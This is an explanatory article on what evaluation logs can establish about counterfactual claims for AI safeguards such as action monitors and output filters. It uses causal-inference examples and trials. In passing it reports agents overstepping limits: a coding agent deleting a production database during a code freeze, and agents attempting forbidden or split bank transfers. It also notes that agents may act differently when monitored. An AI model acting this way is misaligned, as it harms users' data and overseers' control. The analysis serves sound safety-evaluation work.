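# Which counterfactual safety claims about AI systems can evaluation logs establish?

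## What is a counterfactual safety claim, and what does an evaluation log record?

A counterfactual safety claim is a statement about what would have happened if some part of an AI system had been set differently. This part is usually a safeguard, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers or a monitor that scores each action an AI agent proposes and blocks the risky ones. Developers make such claims when they argue that a system is safe enough to release, and investigators make them when they explain an accident. Much of the evidence comes from logs, which are records of sessions in a test or a live product. A session is one conversation or one run of an agent.

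Suppose a company runs a coding agent behind a monitor of this sort. It might claim any of the following:

- The monitor lowers the rate of harm.
- This harm, which occurred with the monitor off, would not have occurred with it on.
- This session, which ended safely with the monitor on, would have ended in harm without it.

Establishing each of these three claims requires different information, although all three sound like ways of saying that the monitor works. A log that is good enough to establish the lower rate may not settle either statement about single sessions.

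In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the production database of its user SaaStr during a code freeze. The incident report blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) treat reports like this one as causal claims and test them. They rebuilt the incident offline in two versions, one whose software tests use the production database and one whose tests use a temporary database, and ran agents built on current models in both. The agents wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. Wang and colleagues count a report as correct for a given model if harm is more frequent with the blamed cause than without it, which is a claim about rates. The experiment can make it more plausible that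 SaaStr would have kept its data with a separate database, but it can't show this directly, because that claim is about a single event, which the rebuilt version resembles only as far as the public sources describe it.

### Potential outcomes and response types

To distinguish such claims, statisticians give every session two potential outcomes. H(1) is whether harm would occur in a given session with the safeguard on, and H(0) is whether harm would occur in the same session with the safeguard off. Each is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. S is the safeguard's actual setting in that session (1 for on, 0 for off), and H is whether harm actually occurred. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace the model to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and credit the statistician Donald Rubin with the name.

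Nobody ever observes both potential outcomes of one session. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. People can still learn about the missing outcome, but only by making assumptions. For example, Holland pointed out that flicking a light switch shows what a lamp does in both positions only if we assume that the lamp is not flickering by itself. The alternative is to estimate an average over many cases rather than learn about a single one.

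Each session falls into one of four response types, depending on its two potential outcomes. Epidemiologists classify the effect of an exposure on a disease the same way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* gives their names for the types, which go back to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. The names appear below, with the safeguard in place of the exposure.

| Response type | H(0) | H(1) | Name in epidemiology | Example for a monitor |
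|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by the safeguard | 1 | 0 | preventive | It blocks a command that would have deleted customer data |
| Harm induced by the safeguard | 0 | 1 | causative | It halts a data migration half way and leaves the records corrupted |
| Harm either way | 1 | 1 | doomed | It scores the damaging command as harmless |
| Safe either way | 0 | 0 | immune | The agent corrects a spelling mistake |

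The definitions allow for induced harm, though it may look far-fetched. A monitor that blocks an action changes what the agent does next.

On this view, a session's type is already fixed before the safeguard acts, much like the length of the prompt, and the setting only determines which of the two outcomes is observed. Greenland and Robins concede that this feature has caused consternation. They add that probabilities of harm can replace the fixed outcomes, which matters for language models because their outputs are partly random.

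### What ties the log to the potential outcomes

A log contains S and H, while the claims concern H(1) and H(0). Two assumptions connect them.

Consistency means that the observed outcome is the potential outcome under the setting the session received, so H = H(1) if S = 1 and H = H(0) if S = 0. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, put it as a condition on interventions, under which setting a variable to the value it already had should change nothing. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a survey of the main causal frameworks, point out that consistency presumes a single well-defined version of the treatment. If a company retunes its monitor's threshold every week and the log records only "on", then H(1) stands for several different outcomes, and it is unclear which version a claim about "the monitor" refers to.

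No interference means that the outcome of one session does not depend on the safeguard settings of other sessions. Vaccination is the standard counterexample, since vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Agents can break the assumption too. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of what existing logs can establish about a change to an agent, lists common memory, budgets and tools as links between agents. If two sessions share a workspace and the monitor blocks a deletion in one, the file remains in place for the other, so the second session's outcome depends on the first session's safeguard setting.

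### What a log holds

A typical log entry records the prompt, the model's output or the agent's sequence of tool calls (the commands through which it acts on files, accounts or websites), the verdict or score of the safeguard's detector, the safeguard setting, and the later outcome, if known. The outcome is often the weakest part of the record. In a test environment, evaluators can build in a way to measure it. *SEAM* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate software through its screens, identifies harm from the server logs of a simulated service site. The server logs each page it serves and each booking the agent confirms, and a run counts as harmful if a confirmed booking matches a hazard condition, such as a 40 °C session whose guest list includes a particular person. The log also shows whether the server delivered the page with the relevant fact about that person, so evaluators can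 distinguish an agent that received the warning from one that never opened the page.

Even there, some outcomes are missing. *SEAM* sets aside runs that end in an infrastructure failure, unparseable output or an exhausted reasoning budget, and reports them separately. Neither potential outcome is known for those runs, and comparing only the remaining runs could mislead if a safeguard made such failures more common. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* recommends watching for unequal dropout between trial conditions and using identical instruments to collect harm data in both. Identical instruments matter here because if staff learn of harms mainly through the monitor's alerts, sessions with the monitor off will look safer than they were.

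An evaluation log cannot record what would have happened under a setting that was not used. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy episode of four steps, in which the third step gets a risk score of 0.97. The system let every step run, and the company is considering a gate that would stop any episode whose score passes 0.94. The gate would have stopped this episode at the third step, which would have prevented a harm at the fourth step but not one at the second. A log that records only whether harm occurred cannot distinguish these cases. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the lack of step-by-step harm records raised the highest harm rate they had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

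Time-stamping the harm closes that gap, but the log still doesn't record a stop, so someone has to state what would follow one. If the gate refuses a step and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would do next, because the refusal never happened. Any claim about the other setting is therefore an inference, though it may be a good one.

### Randomised logs and deployment logs

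How the setting was chosen matters as much as what the log contains. In a randomised evaluation, a coin flip or similar chance process decides whether each session runs with the safeguard on or off, so S is independent of the session's potential outcomes. Each group is then a fair sample of all sessions, and its harm rate estimates how often harm would occur if every session ran with that group's setting. Chance can still put more dangerous sessions in one group than in the other. Greenland and Robins stress that randomisation describes how sessions are assigned and does not guarantee balanced groups, though a substantial imbalance becomes less likely as the groups grow.

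An ordinary deployment log offers no such guarantee. A company might switch the monitor on only for sessions that touch production systems. Those sessions were more dangerous to begin with, so the log may show more harm with the monitor on than off even if the monitor never made anything worse. In Holland's terms, the average of H(1) among sessions with the safeguard on may differ from its average over all sessions.

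The error can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which 74% of treated patients survive, but only 32% of untreated patients do. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one took it. The doctors in the example mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease, so the treated group does better because more of its members are resistant.

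Analysts can try to correct for this by comparing sessions that were equally risky beforehand. To do so, they need a record of whatever influenced the choice of setting. Each session must also have had some chance of either setting, a condition that *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls positivity. If production sessions always get the monitor, the log contains no unmonitored production sessions to compare them with.

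### Three layers of claims

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues define formally. The first layer concerns associations, the second the effects of interventions, and the third what would have happened otherwise. Each layer corresponds to a different kind of safety claim.

| Layer | Safety claim | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| First: association | Logged sessions with the monitor on ended in harm less often than sessions with it off | P(H=1 given S=1) and P(H=1 given S=0) |
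| Second: intervention | Switching the monitor on everywhere would lower the rate of harm | P(H(1)=1) and P(H(0)=1) |
| Third: counterfactual | The harm in this session, which had the monitor off, would not have occurred with it on | whether H(1)=0, given S=0 and H=1 |

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a practical test for telling the upper two layers apart. A claim belongs to the second layer if it depends only on the marginal distributions, meaning how often harm occurs under each setting taken separately. It belongs to the third if it depends on the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of H(1) and H(0) occurs in the same session, or if it concerns the unseen outcome of one particular session. Claims about a particular session are the most demanding. Someone who knew the joint distribution exactly could know, for instance,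 that seven in ten harms of a certain description were preventable, but not whether yesterday's harm was one of them.

A coin bet, which Wang and colleagues' survey of causal frameworks takes from a textbook, illustrates the difference between the second and third layers. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads and guessing tails are equally good on average, so at the second layer the effect of the intervention is zero. At the third layer, we take into account that the coin landed tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

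A log can establish a quantity only if that quantity is identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. This definition assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling error. If two different values would produce the same distribution of data, recording more sessions of the same kind will not show which is correct. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) notes that some third-layer questions remain undetermined even with complete information from the first two layers, such as whether Joe, who received a treatment and died, would be alive had he not received it.

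### A running example

In an invented example, a fair coin decides whether the safeguard is on or off in each of 10,000 sessions. Harm follows 10% of the sessions with the safeguard off and 4% of those with it on. These are the true rates, with no sampling error. By consistency, each cell of the log contains sessions of two response types.

| Setting | Outcome | Sessions | Response types in the cell |
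|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Harm | 500 | prevented, harm either way |
| Off | Safe | 4,500 | induced, safe either way |
| On | Harm | 200 | induced, harm either way |
| On | Safe | 4,800 | prevented, safe either way |

Suzuki, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2013), in *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification*, describe epidemiological data in this way, as visible frequencies built out of types that no one can see. Let p be the share of all sessions in which the safeguard prevents harm, i the share in which it induces harm, e the share with harm either way, and n the share that is safe either way. None of the four can be negative, and they must satisfy:

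p + e = 0.10 (harm with the safeguard off)

i + e = 0.04 (harm with the safeguard on)

p + i + e + n = 1

That makes three equations for four unknowns. There are only four unknowns because the coin gives the sessions with the safeguard on and the sessions with it off the same mix of types. In a deployment log, the mix can differ between the two groups, so Tian and Pearl's general analysis has eight unknowns, one for each type under each setting.

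The claims about single sessions correspond to probabilities that Tian and Pearl define for any cause and effect. Here the cause is the absence of the safeguard, and the effect is harm.

The probability of necessity, PN, is the fraction of harms occurring with the safeguard off that the safeguard would have averted. It is written P(H(1)=0 | S=0, H=1), where the bar means "given". Wu and Wang compare it to the "but for" test in law, which asks whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct.

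The probability of sufficiency, PS, is P(H(0)=1 | S=1, H=0), the fraction of safe sessions with the safeguard on that would have ended in harm without it.

The prevented share is the fraction of all sessions that are harmful without the safeguard and safe with it. It is P(H(0)=1, H(1)=0), or p in the equations above, and the literature calls it the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

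One identity links the three. A session of the prevented type lands in the log either as a harm with the safeguard off or as a safe session with it on, depending on the coin. PN is the fraction of the first cell that such sessions make up, and PS is their fraction of the second, so

prevented share = P(S=0, H=1) × PN + P(S=1, H=0) × PS.

With the counts above, p = 0.05 × PN + 0.48 × PS. The log gives both weights, 500 and 4,800 out of 10,000, but not PN or PS, because each depends on how many sessions in a cell are of the prevented type, and the log shows only the cell's total.

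## Which safety claims can a randomised evaluation settle on its own?

A randomised evaluation can settle any claim in the second layer, which concerns the effects of interventions. By Wu and Wang's test, a claim belongs to that layer if it can be split into questions that each concern one setting of the safeguard. The analyst answers one question using the sessions with the safeguard on and the other using the sessions with it off, then combines the answers. A claim that links the same session's outcomes with the safeguard on and off can't be split this way, and randomisation alone doesn't settle it.

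The average reduction in harm passes the test, though it may not look as if it should. It is the average of H(0) − H(1) over all sessions, and nobody can calculate that difference for even one session. But the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages, so the two harm rates are enough. The response types lead to the same result. In the running example, p + e = 0.10 and i + e = 0.04, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

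p − i = 0.06.

Sessions that would end in harm with or without the monitor cancel out when one harm rate is subtracted from the other. The log establishes that prevented harms outnumber induced ones by 6 in every 100 sessions, but it doesn't establish the rate of prevented harms (p) or of induced harms (i). Careful claims therefore include the word "net". Running all 10,000 sessions with the monitor on rather than off would avert a net 600 harms. It would prevent exactly 600 only if the monitor never induced any.

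The table below applies the test to twelve claims and gives the running example's answer where the log provides one.

| Claim about the monitor | What the claim depends on | Does randomisation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it on everywhere would lower the harm rate by so many points | the two harm rates | Yes: 6 points |
| Switching it on everywhere would lower the harm rate by such a percentage | the two harm rates | Yes: 60% |
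| It would avert so many harms, net, in a year of one million sessions | the two harm rates and the number of sessions | Yes, if the year's sessions resemble the trial's: 60,000 |
| It lowers the harm rate in sessions that touch production systems | the two harm rates within that group | Yes, if the log records which sessions these are |
| It lowered the harm rate among the sessions that had it on | the two harm rates within that group | Yes: 6 points |
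| Every 100 blocks avert so many harms, net | the two harm rates among flagged sessions | Yes, with shadow logging: 50 |
| It prevents harm in such a share of all sessions (prevented share) | the joint distribution | No |
| It makes such a share of all sessions worse off | the joint distribution | No |
| It would have averted such a share of the harms that occurred with it off (PN) | the joint distribution | No |
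| Such a share of the safe sessions with it on would have ended in harm without it (PS) | the joint distribution | No |
| It would lower the harm rate even if agents behaved as they do when unmonitored | the outcome with the monitor on, combined with the behaviour that would occur with it off | No |
| Yesterday's harm would not have occurred with it on | the missing outcome of one session | No |

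A small change of wording can move a claim from one half of the table to the other. Suppose that, whether a monitor is on or off, a third of sessions lose nothing, a third lose $100 and a third lose $200. The median loss is $100 either way, so a trial can establish that the monitor doesn't change the median loss. It can't establish the median saving per session, because the same log is compatible with different savings. If every session would lose the same amount under both settings, the median saving is zero. If the monitor instead turns losses of $200 into $100, losses of $100 into nothing, and zero losses into losses of $200, then two thirds of sessions save $100 and the median saving is $100.

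The relevant half of the table depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to switch the monitor on for everyone can use the net effect, and Wu and Wang regard averages as the right target for policies that cover a whole population. An investigator attributing a past harm to the missing monitor needs PN or something stronger. It is a mistake to quote a 60% reduction in the harm rate as a 60% chance that the monitor would have averted a particular harm.

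### The effect among sessions that had the safeguard

The claim about sessions that had the monitor on is disputed, at least in how it should be classified. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, introduce this kind of claim with a patient who has taken a painful dose of serum and wonders what the chances of recovery would have been with a lower dose. For the monitor, the unknown quantity is P(H(0)=1 | S=1), the rate at which sessions that had the monitor on would have ended in harm with it off. Shpitser and Pearl treat such an expression as a counterfactual because it combines the setting that was actually used, S=1, with the outcome under the other setting, H(0).

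Wu and Wang place the claim in the second layer instead. The claim depends on the frequencies of H(0)=1 and H(1)=1 within the monitored group, but not on how H(0) and H(1) are related within a session. They add that this difference is a matter of convention and implies no disagreement about which data identify the quantity.

A randomised evaluation can identify P(H(0)=1 | S=1), the harm rate that sessions with the monitor on would have had without it. Because a coin flip assigns the monitor independently of the potential outcomes, this rate equals P(H(0)=1 | S=0). By consistency, this is the logged harm rate for sessions with the monitor off, which is 10%. So 500 of the 5,000 sessions with the monitor on would have ended in harm without it. In fact 200 did, so the monitor averted a net 300 harms.

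PS, defined as P(H(0)=1 | S=1, H=0), differs only in that it also conditions on the observed safe outcome. A randomised evaluation cannot settle it alone, because H=0 in a monitored session means H(1)=0, so PS depends on how often H(0)=1 and H(1)=0 hold for the same session.

Outside a trial, the effect among monitored sessions can differ greatly from the average effect. Suppose the company deploys the agent and switches the monitor on only for the 20% of sessions it considers riskiest. Of the monitored sessions, 12% end in harm, compared with 5% of the others, so the log alone makes the monitor look harmful. If the company also has the trial, run on the same mix of sessions, it knows that the harm rate is 10% with the monitor off everywhere. The unmonitored 80% of sessions contribute 4 of those 10 percentage points, so the monitored 20% would contribute the other 6 if the monitor were off.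 That means 30% of them would have ended in harm without the monitor. The monitor therefore lowered their harm rate by 18 percentage points, three times the average effect.

A company without a trial can sometimes estimate the effect of monitoring on the monitored sessions by adjusting for recorded risk, under the conditions already described. Shpitser and Pearl's formula gives the harm rate those sessions would have had without monitoring. It takes the harm rate of unmonitored sessions at each level of risk and weights it by how common that level is among monitored sessions. They also give a causal structure in which observational data identify the average effect of a treatment but not its effect on the treated.

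### Is every blocked request a harm averted?

Blocked requests are easy to count in a log, but the count can overstate the number of harms averted. Some blocked actions would have caused no harm, and a blocked agent sometimes causes the same harm another way.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared attempted with completed violations in a simulated bank. The agents had to make transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger sums. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and the other recorded them but let them through. On requests that called for some arithmetic first, an agent built on the model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of scenarios when the bank blocked them, but completed one in only 41% when the bank allowed them. Since only 41 violations per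 100 scenarios occurred without the safeguard, it prevented at most a net 41, half the number suggested by counting the scenarios with blocked attempts.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the bank's enforcement, but that can't fully explain it, because the 41% comes from the version that enforced nothing. Either some attempts failed for other reasons or the agent acted differently in the two versions. Their example suggests that the agent acted differently. When told to move $2,000, it tried a single transfer in the version that blocked it and two transfers of $1,000 in the version that didn't.

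A medical trial made a better comparison. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, randomised 2,208 hospital patients with acute kidney injury to care with or without an automatic alert. The alert led to more diagnoses and more treatment, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. Counting alerts, or even the treatments that followed them, would have suggested that the alert helped patients. The trial could show otherwise because everyone in both groups had the condition the alert was meant to signal.

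### Shadow logging

Evaluators can make the same comparison for a monitor by shadow logging. They also run the detector in the sessions with the safeguard off, and record its verdict without acting on it. The log then shows which of those sessions the monitor would have blocked and how they ended.

Companies that run website experiments have done this for years. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) measured the effect of advertising in *Ghost Ads* by identifying the people in the control group who correspond to those who saw the advertisement in the other group. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) describes a test of two models that rank product images. Customers in the control group see the old model's ranking, while the new model ranks the images in the background for comparison. The new ranking can also be computed later from stored data, which suggests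 that a company with full transcripts could run its detector on them after the trial.

Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 12% of sessions in each group. It blocks the flagged action when the safeguard is on and only records the flag when the safeguard is off.

| Sessions | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 sessions, 360 harms (60%) | 600 sessions, 60 harms (10%) |
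| Unflagged | 4,400 sessions, 140 harms (3.2%) | 4,400 sessions, 140 harms (3.2%) |
| All | 5,000 sessions, 500 harms (10%) | 5,000 sessions, 200 harms (4%) |

Flagged sessions end in harm 60% of the time without the block and 10% of the time with it, so 100 blocks avert a net 50 harms. A company that reported its 600 blocks as 600 averted harms would claim twice the net figure of 300. Unflagged sessions contribute 2.8 points to the harm rate in both groups, so the whole effect comes from the flagged sessions. These make up 12% of all sessions, so the 50-point reduction among them lowers the overall harm rate by 6 points.

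The claim about blocks now belongs to the second layer, provided that the detector uses only what precedes the block. Its result then does not depend on the coin flip, so the flagged sessions in the two groups are fair samples of the same population, and comparing them gives an average effect within that population. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states the condition for online experiments: whether a unit triggers must not depend on its own treatment or on any other unit's.

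This condition can fail in several ways. An agent that knows it is being monitored may phrase its commands differently from the start, so the monitor flags different sessions in the two groups. Within a session, a block changes what the agent does next, so later flags depend partly on earlier blocks. Evaluators can avoid this by classifying each session by its first flag. The condition also fails if sessions share a workspace and a block in one alters what the detector reads in another.

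If the setting does affect the flags, a claim about sessions that the monitor would flag under both settings belongs to the third layer, because it depends on the joint distribution of the flags under the two settings and the log records only one flag per session. Wu and Wang place such effects, known as principal causal effects, in the third layer.

Comparing the number of flagged sessions in the two groups helps check whether the groups are comparable. If the monitor flagged 700 sessions with the safeguard on and 600 with it off, they probably would not be. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, warn that complicated triggering conditions often produce such mismatches. Equal numbers would suggest that the groups are comparable but not prove it, because a monitor could cause some flags and prevent just as many.

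An evaluation without shadow logging can still recover the effect per block if the safeguard has no effect on unflagged sessions. Dividing the overall reduction of 6 points by the 12% of sessions flagged gives 50 points. Deng and colleagues take this standard estimate from studies in which some people decline the treatment offered to them. But the evaluator then has to assume that harm among unflagged sessions is the same in both groups, which shadow logging made it possible to check in the table above. A monitor that slows every session down, or makes the agent more careful throughout, would violate this assumption.

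The estimate is also noisier without shadow logging. If the running example's rates came from a real sample of this size, the 95% interval for the effect per 100 blocks would run from about 42 to 58 harms without shadow logging, and from about 45 to 55 with it. By Deng and colleagues' rule of thumb, restricting the analysis to triggered cases multiplies the variance by the triggering rate, so a rate of 5% reduces it about twentyfold. Under that rule, the variance here would fall about eightfold, but it actually falls about threefold because harms are concentrated in flagged sessions, which account for much of the noise.

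The figure of 50 is still a net figure. Among 100 flagged sessions, the block might prevent 50 harms and induce none, or prevent 55 and induce 5, and both would produce this log. Shadow logging also requires letting the flagged actions go ahead in the group with the safeguard off, where they cause 360 harms in this example, so it is best suited to a test environment where nothing real can break.

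### What uplift trials estimate

Several recent trials vary people's access to a model rather than a safeguard on it. They measure uplift, how much better people perform with the model than with other tools such as a search engine. Developers use these results to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with model access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared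 with five people without it (6.6%).

The trial identifies the average effect of access, meaning that unlimited data would reveal it, but there were only nine successes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that access makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out no benefit.

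One of the trial's secondary results shows how easily an analysis can lose the protection of randomisation. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with model access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. But attendance comes after random assignment. Like a monitor's flag, it is safe to select on only if the treatment, here model access, does not affect it. If access persuaded some struggling participants to stay, or led others to leave, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Each arm kept 64 people, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could have left each arm.

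Neither comparison can establish claims about individuals, such as whether any of the four participants who succeeded with model access would have failed without it. The trial also does not measure the effect of a safeguard, because Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Its estimate of uplift with the filters off is useful for deciding whether they are needed, but cannot show how much they would reduce uplift. A trial co-author, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that such a trial measures the combined effect of the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it. For instance, about 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting.

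The uplift was much larger on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

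Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 participants with programming experience to one condition each. Another 10 people alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, in a fixed order. Alternation keeps differences between people from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't guarantee that the questions in the two conditions were equally hard. Randomly assigning each question to a condition would balance difficulty on average. Although these 10 people experienced both conditions, nobody answered the same question afresh under both, so the data include only one potential outcome per attempt.

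Zhang and colleagues also conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce misuse, which their trial can't show because no group used the same models with the safeguards switched off. The trial estimates the effect of safeguarded models compared with no models. They base their conclusion on the 89.6% of participants with model access who gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, but the safeguards may have withheld some help without participants noticing or mentioning it. Comparing these results with those of Hong and colleagues, whose models had no classifiers, wouldn't isolate the safeguards' effect either, because the two trials differ in their tasks, participants and settings.

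A missing group also limits part of a study at Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a language model. One group used the model from the start, and another planned without it. A third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with its help on the second. Plans made from scratch with and without the model come from different groups, so random assignment would make the comparison fair. But Gupta and colleagues measure how much the model helps with revision by comparing the third group's second day with its first. People may improve a plan on a second day without a model, and nobody in the study revised without one. Adding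 a fourth group that did so would allow a randomised comparison to settle how much the model helps with revision.

### Which of two safeguards did the work?

Deployed systems often have several safeguards in a row. For example, a company that builds a product on another company's model may add its own filter, while the model's provider already refuses some requests. If a dangerous request fails, the log of final outcomes doesn't show which safeguard stopped it.

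Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, separates the effect of the provider's model from that of a downstream filter in biology assistants. Each request goes to the provider's model first. If the model refuses, the filter never receives a draft answer. If the model answers, the filter can let the answer through, add a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Mahato measures the selectivity of the combined system on matched pairs of prompts, one benign and one with potential for misuse. Selectivity is the share of risky prompts that trigger an intervention minus the share of benign prompts that do. Since the filter acts only on requests that the model has answered, overall selectivity is the model's selectivity plus whatever the filter adds.

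In one of the tests, with 47 pairs and the model Claude Opus 4.5, the provider's refusals alone produced a selectivity of 55.3 points. Selectivity was still 55.3 points with a filter based on wording, and 51.1 with a language model as moderator, so both filters seemed to perform well only because their scores included the provider's refusals. The moderator's reduction of 4.3 points corresponds to two more interventions on benign prompts. Both came from malformed outputs that the study's rules counted against the moderator, as all of its valid verdicts were to let the answer through.

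The provider refused all 47 risky prompts, so the filters had no chance to catch one, and this result does not show that they are useless. In a later test with 104 pairs, the provider let 12 of the risky prompts through. The wording filter caught three of them without blocking any more benign prompts. The moderator caught none and intervened on 11 more benign prompts.

Mahato calls this division accounting over observed actions and not a causal estimate of what the provider would otherwise have done. It does measure the effect of one intervention, which is how many more requests a given filter stops when added behind this provider. The provider decides first, so removing the filter wouldn't change its decision, and the log holds the draft that the user would have received. Neither the log nor shadow logging can show how well the filter would do if the provider stopped refusing, because a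 refused request leaves no draft for the filter to judge. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same requests with the provider's refusals off, and with the filter both on and off. They would also have to measure harm rather than interventions, because a refusal, a deleted paragraph or a blocked command does not by itself show that harm was averted.

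## Why does randomisation leave other claims open?

The log in the running example gives too few equations to determine the shares of the four response types. Two invented mixes of types that both match the log's harm rates of 10% and 4% show what a trial leaves open.

| Response type | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by the safeguard | 6% | 10% |
| Harm induced by the safeguard | 0% | 4% |
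| Harm either way | 4% | 0% |
| Safe either way | 90% | 86% |

In World A, the monitor detects six in ten damaging commands and never causes damage itself. In World B, it stops every damaging command but causes damage by halting some harmless data migrations halfway through.

Now let a fair coin assign the setting in 10,000 sessions of each world.

| Log entry | Sessions | Types in World A | Types in World B |
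|---|---|---|---|
| Off, harm | 500 | 300 prevented, 200 harm either way | 500 prevented |
| Off, safe | 4,500 | 4,500 safe either way | 200 induced, 4,300 safe either way |
| On, harm | 200 | 200 harm either way | 200 induced |
| On, safe | 4,800 | 300 prevented, 4,500 safe either way | 500 prevented, 4,300 safe either way |

Evaluators see only the first two columns, which are the same in both worlds, so running more sessions would not help them distinguish the two. In World A, every harm that occurred with the monitor on would also have occurred without it, while in World B none would. PN, the share of harms with the monitor off that the monitor would have averted, is 60% in World A and 100% in World B. PS, the share of safe monitored sessions that would have ended in harm without the monitor, is about 6% in World A and 10% in World B.

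Two such worlds are enough to prove that neither quantity is identifiable from the trial, by a criterion in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008).

There is also a continuous range of worlds between A and B. Starting from World A, move a share t of all sessions from "harm either way" to "prevented", and an equal share from "safe either way" to "induced":

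p = 0.06 + t, i = t, e = 0.04 − t, n = 0.90 − t.

Neither harm rate changes, so any t from 0 (World A) to 0.04 (World B) fits the log.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker medical example, a trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without the treatment in the second.

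In a real company, engineers could go beyond the table of counts and read the transcripts of the 200 harmful sessions with the monitor on. If most showed a migration halted halfway, World B would look much more likely. But the engineers would still be relying on a judgement that those migrations would otherwise have finished safely, which no transcript records.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

A result that Bareinboim and colleagues call the causal hierarchy theorem shows that Worlds A and B are typical. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes and unobserved background noise. In the running example, the noise covers everything about a session that determines its response type, and one equation computes harm from the noise and the monitor's setting. Anyone who had the complete model could determine whether any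 claim in any of the three layers is true.

Suppose that one such model is the true one. The third layer collapses to the second, relative to that model, if every model that agrees with it about the effects of all interventions also agrees with it about every counterfactual. Experiments would then settle every counterfactual claim. According to the theorem, this almost never happens. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of a collapse would be zero. Models with a collapse exist, but they take up no room among the others, just as a line takes up no area in a square.

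For a trial of one safeguard, the comparison with a square is literal. The harm rate with the monitor off runs along one side and the rate with it on runs along the other, so each possible trial result is a point. The result allows a single mix of response types only on the edges, where one of the rates is exactly 0 or 1. For example, if no monitored session ended in harm, no session could be one that the monitor harms or one that ends in harm either way, so the monitor would prevent every harm that occurs without it. Everywhere inside the square, a small share of sessions can move between types without changing either rate, as in the step from World A towards World B. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general theorem in much the same way, by swapping a model's responses with a small probability so that no experiment reveals the difference. Their example of a collapse is a deterministic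 model in which one variable copies another.

The theorem rules out an exact answer, but an inexact one can still be useful. If the monitor cut the harm rate from 10% to 0.1%, PN could be anything from 99% to 100%, and few people would care where in that range it lay. Without a collapse, experiments alone leave at least one third-layer claim open, but they may settle others, and analysts can add assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result, and present it as a reason to study which assumptions allow which conclusions.

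### Can an experiment verify the missing assumption?

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that a further trial can't test those assumptions either. Ibeling and Icard, two of the four people who proved the original theorem, prove a second version based on which models are close to one another, meaning that they produce similar distributions of data. This version doesn't depend on how one measures the size of a set of models.

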